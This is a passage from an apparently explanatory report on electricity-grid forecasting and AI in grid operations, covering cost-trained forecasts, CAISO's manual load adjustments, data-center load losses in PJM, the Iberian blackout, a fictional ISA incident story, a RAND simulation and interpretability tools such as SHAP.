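Accuracy still matters. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the more accurate kind of model led to lower costs. Costs were 22.3 percent higher than with a perfect forecast when they used a neural network with a MAPE of 5.36 percent, and 24.0 percent higher when they used a linear regression with a MAPE of 5.77 percent. They ran the simulations on a modified 30-bus test network with six generators and three batteries, using real load data from a forecasting competition. They trained the models on data from 2004 to 2006 and tested them on data from 2007.

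Error and cost also rose and fell together over the day, and both were highest in the late afternoon and early evening. Accuracy doesn't explain all of that pattern, though. In the morning, the simulated batteries had plenty of energy and the plants had room to adjust. From mid-afternoon, load was climbing and the batteries and plants could do less to correct a mistake, so an error of the same size cost more.

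Another test comes from an international competition at Monash University in Australia. Entrants had to forecast the electricity use of six buildings and the output of six solar installations for every quarter-hour of November 2020, then schedule classes and batteries to keep the energy bill low. The bill included a charge that grew with the square of the month's highest load. In *How to predict and optimise with asymmetric error metrics*, Abolghasemi and Bean (2022) ran one scheduling program on eight forecasts and, as a ninth input, the actual values. The correlation between mean absolute error (MAE) and cost was 0.90, where 1 would mean that cost rises with error in a straight line.

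That figure overstates how closely error and cost are related, because one of the nine points is the perfect forecast, which has no error and by far the lowest cost. Without it, the published numbers give a correlation of about 0.6 across the eight real forecasts. Some forecasts with smaller errors led to higher bills. One team's forecast had an MAE of 68 kilowatts (kW) and led to a bill of $35,040, while Bean's entry had a larger error of 78 kW and a smaller bill of $34,252. A third forecast also had an MAE of 68 kW, with almost the same split between over- and under-forecasting as the first, but its bill was $34,233.

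In these exceptions, luck in the search may account for some of the difference between the bills. The scheduling problem was so hard that the program usually stopped before it could prove that it had the best schedule. The estimated gap was 3 to 10 percent, and the bills differ by only about 2 percent.

Abolghasemi and Bean's results also show exceptions to the rule that under-forecasting is worse. Among the competition forecasts, cost correlated at 0.80 with the average under-forecast and only 0.08 with the average over-forecast, probably because a scheduler who expects low demand in an hour will schedule classes and battery charging then, and pay for the resulting peak. But when they scaled the actual values up or down by 10 to 50 percent, the over-forecasts cost more in four of the five pairs. Which direction is more expensive depends on the prices, the equipment and when the errors occur,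 so a utility has to work it out for its own grid.

On this evidence, replacing a poor forecast with a good one usually saves money, but choosing between two good forecasts by their average error is a much less reliable way to do so. Beyond some point, further accuracy may also save very little. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1997 study that found no noticeable saving from reducing load forecast error below 5 percent, though grids then had far less wind and solar power to balance.

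### Why California's operators adjust their load forecasts

Grid operators in California routinely add megawatts to forecasts, as in the last row of the table above. CAISO runs a series of markets that dispatch power plants, first an hour ahead, then for every 15 minutes and finally for every 5 minutes. Each market uses a load forecast that human operators can raise or lower by hand.

The *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), by CAISO's market monitoring department, gives two reasons why operators add to the load forecast. They want to allow for inaccuracies in the market's models, and they want spare capacity that can raise its output quickly. Between 6 and 7 p.m., when solar output is falling and demand is high, they added an average of about 1,400 MW to the forecast in the 15-minute market in 2025, but only about 430 MW in the 5-minute market. The gap suggests that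 operators added much of the 1,400 MW to get plants ready, because the two figures would probably be closer if they had simply expected that much more load.

The adjustments can be much larger on difficult days. Midday adjustments of 2,500 MW or more came mostly on March 14 and 15, when solar output was unusually low. Most of the extreme evening values came during a record-breaking heat wave in late May.

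Because of this caution, the 15-minute market buys power for more load than operators expect, which contributes to higher prices there than in the 5-minute market. CAISO's operators also use these adjustments more heavily in the 15-minute market than those of any other area in the western real-time market. At its *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) in January, CAISO reported that better processes had reduced its use of the adjustments and lowered costs. The annual figures are consistent with reduced use in the evening, when the average peak adjustment was about 400 MW lower in 2025 than in the two previous years. In the morning, however, the highest hourly average rose from about 70 MW in 2024 to 770 MW in 2025.

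It is hard to tell whether the adjustments are worth their cost, because the shortages they may have prevented didn't happen. The adjustments do show that experienced operators want something other than the most accurate forecast. Anyone who compared the adjusted forecast with actual load would find it too high in the evening, and could wrongly blame the forecasting model.

### Training a model on the cost of its decisions

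If the most useful forecast isn't the most accurate one, engineers can train a model to produce the useful one directly. This method, called decision-focused learning, adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to reduce the cost of the resulting decisions, rather than the average squared error that ordinary training reduces.

For each day in the training data, the model first makes a forecast *f*. Dispatch software then turns *f* into a plan *z*(*f*), and the training program prices that plan against what really happened, *y*. One common measure of how badly the forecast did is

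regret = *C*(*z*(*f*), *y*) − *C*(*z*(*y*), *y*)

The second term is the cost of the plan that a perfect forecast would have produced. The program calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the regret by tracing its effect from parameter to forecast, from forecast to plan and from plan to cost. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the regret and repeats the process with more data.

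Li and colleagues explain that the middle link is the difficult one. Suppose a model forecasts prices of $30 and $31 per MWh for two power plants. Raising the first forecast to $30.50 leaves the plan unchanged, which gives the training program no information about which way to adjust the forecast. Raising it to $31.01 suddenly switches production to the other plant. Researchers get around this by smoothing the problem, adding random variation to it, or replacing the true cost with a simpler curve.

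Zhang and colleagues took the last of these routes. For each hour of the day, they simulated 10,000 forecasts spread evenly from 10 percent too low to 10 percent too high, calculated what each error would cost on their 30-bus network, and fitted a curve to the results. They then trained a separate neural network for each hour on that hour's curve. The MAPE rose slightly, from 5.36 to 5.49 percent, while the extra cost fell from 22.3 to 19.2 percent. The new models overestimated load in 54 percent of hours, up from 52 percent. Using a single curve for the whole day was worse on both measures, with a MAPE of 5.68 percent and an extra cost of 21.6 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from accounting for how the cost of errors varies by hour, and a general bias toward high forecasts would have captured little of it.

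Xu and colleagues found that accuracy and cost diverged much more when they included the dispatch problem in the training. Their model forecast solar output on the 14-bus network. After ordinary training, it had a MAPE of 6.89 percent, and running the grid cost an average of £491.52 an hour. After training on cost, its MAPE rose to 22.68 percent, but the average cost fell to £474.21. This 3.5 percent saving was about half of what perfect solar forecasts would have achieved, which would have lowered the cost to £456.36.

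The model had learned to forecast too little sun. This affects the dispatch software in the same way as a load forecast that is too high, because other plants have to be ready to produce more. Xu and colleagues trained and evaluated the model on the same year of data, so the finding that it saves money is more certain than the amount. In a further test, they also let load differ from its forecast. In the worst cases, using the pessimistic solar model could cost less than having perfect knowledge of the sun, because its cautious solar forecasts also helped protect against unexpected load.

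### Limits of training on cost

The first obstacle is computing effort, because the training program has to solve a dispatch problem repeatedly for every example. *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (Xu and Teng, 2026) lists nine earlier studies that combined neural forecasters with dispatch or market decisions. Five used networks of 6 or 14 buses, and four had no network. An earlier method by Xu and colleagues did not finish training within an hour on a 118-bus network. In August 2026, Xu and Teng used a different method to train a model on a network of that size with full 24-hour schedules. One pass through the training data took about 10 minutes, compared with about 39 minutes using existing software.

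That is real progress, but the test network had 34 conventional generators, while ERCOT manages about 1,250 generating units. Almost all of the extra computation happens during training, though. Once trained, the model produces a forecast as quickly as any other of its kind, and the dispatch software doesn't need to change.

A harder problem is that the result can only be as good as the cost model. Most of B's $1,052,000 bill comes from the assumption that disconnecting customers costs $5,000 per MWh. At $500 per MWh, the bill would be $152,000. Nobody knows the true figure exactly, and it differs between a hospital and an empty warehouse. A model trained on the lower figure would take more risks with customers' supply and still get an excellent training score.

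In an example from Li and colleagues, the rules require a utility to buy some reserve the day before. With a perfect forecast, the utility never uses that reserve, so the money looks wasted. If the forecast is 3 percent too low, the utility uses up the reserve and spends less overall. A model trained to minimize this cost would learn to forecast low, and the utility would use up its reserve on ordinary days and have none left if a power plant failed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a "strategic forecast" may sacrifice reliability. Including the risk of equipment failure in the cost model would prevent this, but it makes the dispatch problem larger and slower to solve.

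Costs also change when a utility adds batteries or adopts new operating rules. Xu and colleagues tested one such change by adding stability limits to the dispatch problem. Compared with ordinary training, the model trained without those limits still saved 2.0 percent and one trained with them saved 2.6 percent, so the outdated cost model did little harm in that case. However, Xu and colleagues warn that training a model for one kind of decision can worsen its results for another, and they propose checking in advance whether training for each decision would move the model's parameters in similar directions.

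Cost-trained forecasts are also harder to check. If an ordinary solar forecast is 20 percent too low day after day, an engineer knows something is wrong. With a cost-trained model, the same error could be an intended result of the training, or it could come from a broken sensor. The usual range for the error score becomes so wide that a real fault can fall within it. Some methods have the model produce the plan directly, without a forecast, so there is no prediction to compare with the actual load. Li and colleagues add that such plans may violate the grid's limits, and that the available corrections either make the plan more expensive or don't always work.

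Hong and Lee found a related problem in models they had trained to avoid large under-forecasts. In severe cases, the models raised the whole forecast, which moved the average error from 109 MW too high to 1,862 MW too high. Hong and Lee call this "fake safety." Adding 200 MW to all of B's forecasts would have the same effect. B would seem to need no reserve, but that capacity would only have moved into the forecast, where it is harder to see. To prevent this, Hong and Lee penalize a model during training if its average error, or the share of hours in which it over-forecasts, exceeds a set limit.

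A utility can also keep the safety margin separate from the forecast. In the invented example, leaving B's forecasts alone and holding 50 MW more reserve reduces the cost of B's errors to $64,000, plus the cost of holding the extra reserve. Adding 50 MW to every forecast instead reduces the cost of the errors to $56,000. Changing the forecasts may be a little cheaper, but if they are left alone, an engineer can still compare them with the actual load and see that they are 200 MW too low every evening.

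## How acceptable actions can add up to a disturbance

Thousands of devices doing the same reasonable thing at the same moment can cause trouble for a utility, even if it knows how large its forecast errors are and holds enough reserve to cover them. In a failure of interaction like this, every device and program stays within its own limits, but their combined effect harms the grid. Leveson uses the term "component interaction accident" for accidents that result from these failures, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

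Engineers can end a disturbance caused by a faulty part or a wrong forecast by repairing the part or correcting the forecast. But a disturbance caused by interaction would happen again even if they replaced every device with a perfect copy and corrected every forecast.

### Twenty thousand batteries and one price

In an invented example, an island grid has 20,000 home batteries, each able to deliver 5 kW. At 6:00 p.m. the price of electricity jumps, and the software in every battery starts selling power, which is a sensible response for each battery on its own. Within a second or two, supply exceeds demand by 20,000 × 5 kW = 100 MW. If the island's frequency moves by 1 Hz for every 400 MW of imbalance, it rises by 100/400 = 0.25 Hz before slower controls act, which takes it outside the typical range of 0.2 Hz either side of normal.

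Dispatch software rebalances the grid over the next few minutes. At 7:00 the price drops, and each battery switches from discharging at 5 kW to charging at 5 kW. This time their combined power changes by 200 MW, and frequency falls by 0.5 Hz.

An engineer who collected the logs for 6:00 p.m. would find this:

| Log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Each battery | Discharging at 5 kW, its rated maximum |
| The battery company's software | 20,000 batteries responding, none out of range |
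| Price feed | Correct price, published on time |
| Forecast of household demand | Correct to within 1 percent |
| Control-room frequency recorder | Sudden rise of 0.25 Hz |

Only the last entry is abnormal, and it doesn't identify the batteries. A factory that suddenly lost its connection would leave the same trace.

Nobody predicted the 100 MW, but even with a perfect forecast, the operators would have needed plants that could shed 100 MW in the same second. A better remedy than forecasting is to have each battery wait for a random time of up to ten minutes. The 100 MW then arrives at about 10 MW a minute, which governors and automatic generation control can follow. The average owner loses five minutes of selling at the high price, which amounts to about 0.4 kWh. However, no owner has a reason to wait alone, because one battery changes the island's frequency by only about a hundred-thousandth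 of a hertz.

### A fictional investigation

In April 2025, the International Society of Automation (ISA) published a briefing, *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, that uses a fictional story to illustrate a similar failure and the investigation that followed. The briefing came out of research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC, with a group of equipment suppliers, and isn't an official ISA position. It is mainly about where to forbid generative AI from acting without a person.

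In the story "Orchestration of Prosumers Causes Grid Disruption," a distribution company and a balancing authority are looking for better ways to coordinate prosumers, customers who can also send energy back to the grid. Jim operates the software that manages customer-owned equipment. He decides how much power an electric-vehicle charging station may draw using day-ahead forecasts from support vector machines, an older kind of machine-learning model.

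Jim is invited to a meeting about a seemingly inexplicable failure on the feeder, the local line that supplies the charging station. The SCADA system shows that the feeder has disconnected, and the SCADA operator concludes from the alarms that it was overloaded. Jim checks his activity log and recalls that his AI assistant had advised him to set the station's limit according to the forecast. The team confirms that the chargers drew more power than the feeder had available. Jim turns the station down by hand while the SCADA operator reroutes power to restore the feeder. By then the incident has destabilized grid operations and put the company out of compliance with its contracts for flexible demand. The briefing places the event in its highest class of criticality because the assistant could also have run without Jim's approval.

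The incident team's root-cause analysis has three points:

1. A system outside SCADA's direct control was making decisions that could affect the state of the grid.
2. Jim raised the load available to the charging station on the basis of machine-learning outputs that later proved incorrect.
3. Safeguards could have prevented the failure. If the two systems had been connected, with software checks and regular queries of SCADA's live data, Jim would have known sooner that he had to change the station's settings.

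Despite the title, the trouble in the story comes from a charging station drawing too much power, and no customer sends power back. The second point also describes an ordinary forecast error. With a correct forecast, Jim would presumably have set a lower limit and the feeder would have held. The story is therefore only partly about interaction, in that one system had the live readings while another set the limit.

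With a small change, the example would consist entirely of acceptable actions. Suppose the feeder has 3 MW to spare and two charging companies each forecast this correctly. If each raises its station's limit by 3 MW, the feeder ends up 3 MW over its rating. The team's remedy might not prevent this, because if both companies query SCADA at the same moment, both will read 3 MW to spare and pass the check. They would need a way to reserve capacity, so that the second company sees what the first has already taken.

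### RAND's model of uneven AI use

Grid companies won't all adopt AI at once, so for years only some will have it. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, simulates such a mixture. It adapts a published model in which generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which buy power on behalf of many consumers, choose how much to take. All players incur a heavy penalty if total production and total consumption don't match. Overall welfare is the aggregators' benefit minus the generators' costs and the penalty.

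In each round, the program picks one player at random to make a new choice, unless a simulated network fault has cut that player off. The probability that the player picks action *a* is

Pr(*a*) = exp[*T* · *u*(*a*)] / Σ exp[*T* · *u*(*a*′)]

where *u*(*a*) is the player's payoff from *a*, and the sum runs over all the actions *a*′ that the player can consider. The parameter *T* sets how reliably players choose well. At a high *T* they nearly always take the best action, and at a low *T* they often take a worse one.

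In the main experiment, players with AI could consider every possible action, while the others could consider only actions close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve players of each kind. In two further cases, they gave it to six players of only one kind. They ran each case 50 times for 1,000 rounds.

With one AI user of each kind, welfare rose slowly but steadily toward its maximum. With a few more, it rose faster and stayed fairly stable. (The paper is inconsistent about whether this happened with three or six of each kind.) With even more, it rose fastest, but in a growing number of runs it then drifted away from the maximum toward a much worse equilibrium. In the baseline runs, where every player could consider every action, no run that reached the worse equilibrium recovered.

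Tapia and colleagues attribute this to the size of the mistakes. All players occasionally choose badly. If a player is limited to small moves, the mistake is small and the next player can offset it. A player with the full range of moves can make a very large mistake, and the next player may be the wrong kind to correct it or may add another mistake. Players without AI therefore acted as a buffer.

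When every player was limited to small moves, the simulations were stable, but welfare settled at a lower level than in simulations with a few AI users.

Three other advantages of AI did not cause the problem: acting more often, losing the network connection less often, and choosing the best available action more reliably. This suggests that the problem depends on how far a player can move in one step, which has little to do with AI specifically. Tapia and colleagues also changed only one advantage at a time, so the players with the widest range were no better than the others at avoiding bad choices. A company that bought AI would expect both a wider range and better choices.

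The model is much simpler than a real grid. It has no lines that can overload, no cascading failures and no customers who also produce power, and Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the model they started from. They call their findings suggestive. They advise limiting the range of actions open to AI, using it in less critical positions or keeping a person in charge.

### Data centers leaving the PJM grid

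Large-scale interaction failures have happened without AI controlling the equipment. The clearest examples are in northern Virginia, where the utility Dominion serves the world's densest cluster of data centers. PJM, the system operator there, covers a territory that extends from the mid-Atlantic coast to Illinois.

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed and short-circuited a 230-kilovolt (kV) line. Relays disconnected the line within a few hundredths of a second. Most faults on overhead lines are brief, so utilities program their equipment to reconnect a line automatically in case the fault has gone. This fault persisted, and the equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end. The original fault and these attempts produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, the relays cleared all six properly. None lasted longer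 than 66 milliseconds, but each lowered the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

Data centers protect their computers from such dips with batteries or flywheels that take over instantly. Many also have a counter that, after three dips, typically within one minute, switches the data center to its own generators until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 MW of load left the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it data center load that the utility had not disconnected. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the utility's reconnection sequence and the counters.

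Based on the published times, if every attempt after the second dip had come only 45 seconds later, no three dips would have fallen within one minute, and a counter with the typical settings would not have acted. The utility had no reason to choose that timing because it didn't know about the counters.

Losing so much load raised the frequency to 60.047 Hz and the voltage to 7 percent above normal. Operators had to switch off capacitor banks, which raise voltage, but the grid was never in serious danger. A similar event removed about 1,500 MW of load in February 2025.

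The largest one came on July 22, 2026. At 7:56 a.m. a conductor pulled free of its connector on another 230 kV line, apparently because someone had tightened the bolts incorrectly. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation by PJM and Dominion, puts the resulting loss of load at about 3,800 MW, compared with 3,000 MW in early reports. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW in about a minute.

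In Dominion's preliminary account, load left the grid in two waves. First, data centers drawing 2,970 MW disconnected to protect themselves during attempts to reconnect the line. Lightly loaded lines run at a higher voltage, so the loss of this load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. The timing of the two waves is uncertain because PJM's load had already fallen by nearly 3,800 MW almost a minute before the second wave appears in Dominion's log.

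Frequency reached 60.092 Hz. If it started near 60 Hz, moving it by 1 Hz would take an imbalance of roughly 41,000 MW, about a hundred times as much as on the invented island. The 20,000 home batteries would barely change the frequency of a grid that size. PJM corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, well inside the 30 minutes that NERC allows, and reported no significant effect on reliability.

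Almost everything in this event worked as intended. Dominion found no fault in its relays, and the data centers kept running. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-center power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that such a transfer looks like a success in a data center's event log. Savalia says no individual setting was wrong. Emanuel Bernabeu of PJM disagrees, saying the data centers are too sensitive and disconnect too early.

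The data centers' settings made sense for their owners, since moving to batteries costs almost nothing and a computer crash can cost a great deal. The settings were bad for the grid, but no NERC standard applied to data centers at the time. The badly tightened bolts were a defect, and Dominion also found that one data center had fed current back into the fault. But a grid has to survive the loss of a single line from any cause, and even with sound bolts, the settings would still have conflicted with the grid's needs at the next fault.

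### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power completely, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. It was the first European blackout to result from a cascade of excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (March 2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of interacting factors rather than a single root cause.

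Voltage depends on reactive power, a back-and-forth flow of energy that does no useful work. Plants that absorb it lower the voltage around them. Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran with a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output. For example, a plant producing 100 MW and absorbing 20 units of reactive power would absorb only 10 when its output fell to 50 MW, regardless of the voltage.

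Shortly after noon, power began to oscillate between parts of the European grid. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. This worked, but it left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. At 12:32 large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW and therefore absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage further. According to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a transformer near Granada then disconnected 355 MW of generation because of high voltage. Nineteen seconds later plants near Badajoz dropped another 727 MW, and 928 MW more followed within two seconds. Plants that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for those that remained. By 12:33:24 the peninsula had lost its last link to the rest of Europe.

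The panel's findings allow a rough division between the parts that followed their rules and those that didn't:

| Part | Within its rules? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar plants with fixed power factor | Yes | Absorbed less reactive power as output fell |
| Spain's upper voltage limit of 435 kV (Portugal's was 420) | Yes | Left little or no margin before plants disconnected |
| Measures against the oscillations | Yes | Raised voltage |
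| Reactors, which lower voltage, switched by hand | Yes, this was normal practice | About 42 percent of capacity was not connected in time |
| Automatic disconnection of customers | Yes | Responded to low frequency and could not stop the voltage cascade |
| Several large conventional plants | No, unless they had exemptions | Gave less voltage support than required |
| Overvoltage protection at many plants | Often not | Disconnected plants too early, some with no delay |

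The first five rows fit the definition of a failure of interaction, but the last two are ordinary failures to comply. This makes the blackout a mixed case and a weaker example than the events in Virginia. The panel found in simulations that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. To learn whether full compliance alone would have been enough, an investigator would need to run a substitution test that simulates the same plants with only their faulty settings corrected.

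Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said that it "did not fail," according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). That can be true in the sense that it broke no rule, but it doesn't show that the rules were adequate. The panel recommends changing several, including the voltage limit and the manual switching of reactors.

Voltage in Spain stayed more than 10 percent above normal for 16 seconds, which did not count as a violation on the official European severity scale because the threshold is 30 seconds. The oscillations didn't count as violations either, according to the part of the panel's report that appears in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026). The time threshold keeps harmless spikes out of the statistics, but here the grid collapsed before 30 seconds had passed.

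The batteries' price signal has a real counterpart. According to Enlit, the panel also warned that solar plants can cut their output abruptly when prices turn negative, which causes sudden changes in power flow. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, notes that changes in market schedules at the top of the hour have contributed to oscillations. Both examples show that plants already change their output together in response to a shared signal or clock, though neither proves that a price caused the 500 MW reduction on April 28.

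### Whether AI changes the problem

A protection engineer could fairly object that none of this is new. Savalia calls the lack of coordination between two protection schemes the oldest failure mode in the field. Bernabeu points out that wind and solar plants also used to disconnect during minor disturbances, until the industry wrote rules for them. On this view, better coordination rules would have prevented the Virginia events and much of the Iberian blackout, whether a relay, a timer or a learned model operated the equipment.

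Such rules are being developed for data centers. Under PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), a data center would have to stay connected for at least 0.25 seconds when voltage falls below half of normal. The longest dip in July 2024 lasted about a quarter of that time. Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026) reports that NERC's first standards for such loads will cover sites of 50 MW or more. Requirements for riding through dips aren't due until 2027. Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to federal regulators in November.

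The objection is right about the cause of these events and largely right about the remedy. A rule about what a device may do at its connection to the grid works whatever logic the device uses. But devices differ in how engineers can discover that they need the rule. A data center's counter is set to three dips in one minute, and an engineer can read that setting and compare it with the utility's reconnection sequence. If anyone had made this comparison before July 2024, the conflict would have been obvious.

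A learned model that schedules batteries has no setting that shows the price at which it will start to sell. To find that price for 20,000 copies of the model, engineers have to run it on many combinations of price, weather and battery charge, and repeat the tests each time the vendor retrains it. Two companies' models could also learn to sell in the same minute because they were trained on the same prices, even if neither company knows about the other. This is a reason to expect more of these failures as AI spreads, but so far the only evidence specific to AI is a fictional story and a simplified simulation.

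A utility can protect itself before it has better evidence. On the invented island, the limit of 5 kW on each battery did not prevent the disturbance, but a limit of 10 MW a minute on all the batteries together would have, provided someone had the authority to impose it on every company that controls them.

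## Why the cause is hard to identify

After a disturbance like the one on the invented island, an investigator may find that nobody can explain why a system produced its output. This opacity has several sources, which different people could remove. Even with access to every record, the investigator may find half a dozen conditions that contributed to the failure and no obvious reason to call one of them the root cause.

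### Sources of opacity

Suppose a neural network with a million parameters produces a forecast that is 300 MW too low one evening, and a utility engineer wants to know why. The engineer can print every parameter and repeat every multiplication, but nobody can read a rule such as "expect less industrial load on cold Fridays" from those numbers. Researchers are working on tools that might help, such as the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into simpler patterns that a person can try to name. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), autoencoders can help uncover mislabeled training data but often find nothing when the inputs differ from those in training. This is a serious limitation for a utility, which mostly investigates unusual evenings.

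The utility could also have chosen a model that people can read. An explainable boosting machine, for example, learns a separate curve for each input and adds up their values, so an engineer can look up how many megawatts the temperature curve adds at 20°F.

In other cases the engineer can't see the model because the vendor keeps it secret. Even a formula with three terms is then opaque to the utility. The vendor could disclose the model within a day, and a large utility can insist on access before it buys. Stewart and colleagues add that, in the longer term, some of these vendors will go out of business. A contract can allow for that by having a third party hold a copy of the model.

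The model may also be fine and the data wrong. Stewart and colleagues describe grid data as fragmented across SCADA, smart meters, asset records and fast time-stamped sensors, each with its own sampling rate, so someone has to write code to combine them. Suppose the programmer fills gaps in the smart-meter data with last week's readings without telling anyone. The model then receives a complete set of believable numbers, some of them a week old. The utility's own staff can keep this from going unnoticed by documenting the code, which takes little effort while the programmer still works there. Missing logs also make the cause harder to find.

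The differences between these problems matter because an investigator who attributes them all to AI being a black box may commission a study of the neural network when a call to the vendor, or ten minutes with a script, would have answered the question.

### Operators who correct the output

Operators can hide a fault by correcting for it. In another invented case, a model forecasts 200 MW too little every winter evening, and operators have learned to add 200 MW by hand. If the utility stores only the corrected forecasts, the model looks accurate in the records. When the operator who made most of the corrections retires, the error reappears and looks like a fault that began that week.

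People can correct a model without knowing what is wrong with it. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people an explainable boosting machine that predicts hourly bike rentals. They had deliberately trained it on too little data, so it made systematic mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Participants could see curves showing how each input affected the model's predictions, and they practiced on 16 cases with feedback. Their own predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. But when asked to pick the range of an input in which the model was badly wrong, they were right only about a third of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing. A chat assistant that answered questions about the model helped no more than a fixed list of questions and answers.

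These results are preliminary, and the model did badly on half the practice cases, far more often than operators would see. Still, the results make it plausible that everyone in a control room could know to add 200 MW without anyone being able to explain why. California's adjustments are even harder to interpret because operators there also add megawatts to have spare capacity ready, so an investigator can't tell from the size of an adjustment how much of it compensates for a fault.

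Operators' corrections can also become training data for later models. A load forecaster is fairly safe from this, because the utility can train it on the load that customers actually drew. Many other tasks have no such measurement, so the model has to be trained to treat what operators did as correct. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* describes AI tools that learn by observing how operators respond to grid data and by listening to their phone conversations. Such a tool would learn to add 200 MW on winter evenings. If the vendor later repaired the forecasting model, the tool would still add 200 MW, making the result too high. Engineers could search the tool's code for weeks without finding the cause, because the original fault was in the forecasting model and has since been fixed.

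*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams, 2021) describes "bursting," a related problem that control engineers encountered decades ago in adaptive controllers, which estimate the behavior of the equipment they control while running. During a long stable period, the signals varied too little for good estimates, so the estimates drifted until the controller suddenly began to oscillate. The oscillation made the signals vary again, which improved the estimates and steadied the controller, so an engineer who arrived afterward would have found it working normally. In principle, operators who smooth out every deviation could similarly deprive a continually learning model of the varied data it needs.

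Control-room operators and the data team have to work together to make the cause easier to identify. The data team needs the original forecast and the correction as separate entries, and only the operators know the reason for the correction.

### The suppliers' rule on repeatable models

In *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, equipment suppliers propose a "bright line" for AI in control systems. In the most critical systems, where a malfunction could set off a cascading outage, conventional machine learning would be allowed to act on its own, but generative AI would only advise a person, the "command broker," who makes the decision. Generative AI would be allowed to take limited actions by itself only in the least critical systems.

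The reason given for this difficulty is that a generative model may answer the same question differently each time. A deterministic program always returns the same output for the same input, so engineers can test it and rely on the result.

Repeatability helps engineers investigate a failure, but getting the same forecast again doesn't explain why the model produced it or make it a good forecast. On the cold evening described earlier, engineers could give the forecasting model the same inputs and should get 5,000 MW again. If they got 5,300 MW, they would know that their records of the inputs or of the model version were wrong. They could also change one input at a time to see how the forecast changed. In the suppliers' own fictional story, a wrong forecast overloaded the feeder even though Jim's forecasts came from support vector machines, which are repeatable. Under the suppliers' rule,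 such a model could have set the charging limit without Jim.

Repeatability depends on how engineers run a model as well as on what kind it is. A language model usually picks each word partly at random. Engineers can switch that off or save the random numbers, and the model will then usually give the same answer to the same input, although small rounding differences between runs can still change it. Conventional machine-learning models can keep adjusting during use, as the briefing points out. When a model updates every night, engineers can reproduce Monday's forecast on Friday only if someone saved Monday's version.

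The suppliers have a better argument for treating generative models more strictly, which is that their range of possible inputs is too wide to test well. Engineers can try a fair sample of what a simple load forecaster might encounter because it takes only a few dozen numbers, but nobody can do the same for a language model, which accepts any text. The argument applies equally to a neural network that reads thousands of sensors, even if it always gives the same output for the same input.

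Ordinary control software has a similar problem. According to the briefing, some engineers consider about 20,000 lines of code the upper limit for formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program does what it should. Modern industrial controllers are well beyond that. For certain systems whose failure would have extremely serious consequences, engineers therefore added a simple device, which they could test completely, to keep the complex controller within safe limits. Such a device would also work with either kind of AI. It would protect the grid, but an investigator would still have to find out why the model's output reached those limits.

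### Feature attribution, step by step

Engineers who can run a model but can't tell how it works often use feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the model's output. The best-known tool, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a model forecasts 5,000 MW from only two inputs, the temperature and the day of the week. (The numbers are invented.)

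1. Average the model's forecasts over past data. This gives 4,000 MW, so there are 1,000 MW to explain.
2. Fix the temperature at this evening's value and let the day vary as it did in the past. The average is now 4,700 MW.
3. Fix the day instead and let the temperature vary. The average is 4,200 MW.
4. Add the inputs in each possible order. If temperature comes first, it adds 700 MW and the day then adds 300. If the day comes first, it adds 200 MW and temperature then adds 800.
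5. Average over the orders. Temperature gets 750 MW and the day gets 250 MW, which together make 1,000.

For a model with *d* inputs, the score of input *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* runs over every set of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the average forecast with those inputs fixed. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets, so SHAP estimates the scores from a sample.

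In the earlier invented case where the weather feed switched to Celsius in July, SHAP scores would have shown temperature pulling the forecast far down on a hot day, and an engineer would have checked the feed and found the problem in minutes. SHAP helps much less when the model lacks an input it needs. If the unexpected demand on the cold evening came from a new factory that the model had no data on, SHAP would still divide the forecast among temperature, day and the other inputs, and the factory would get no score.

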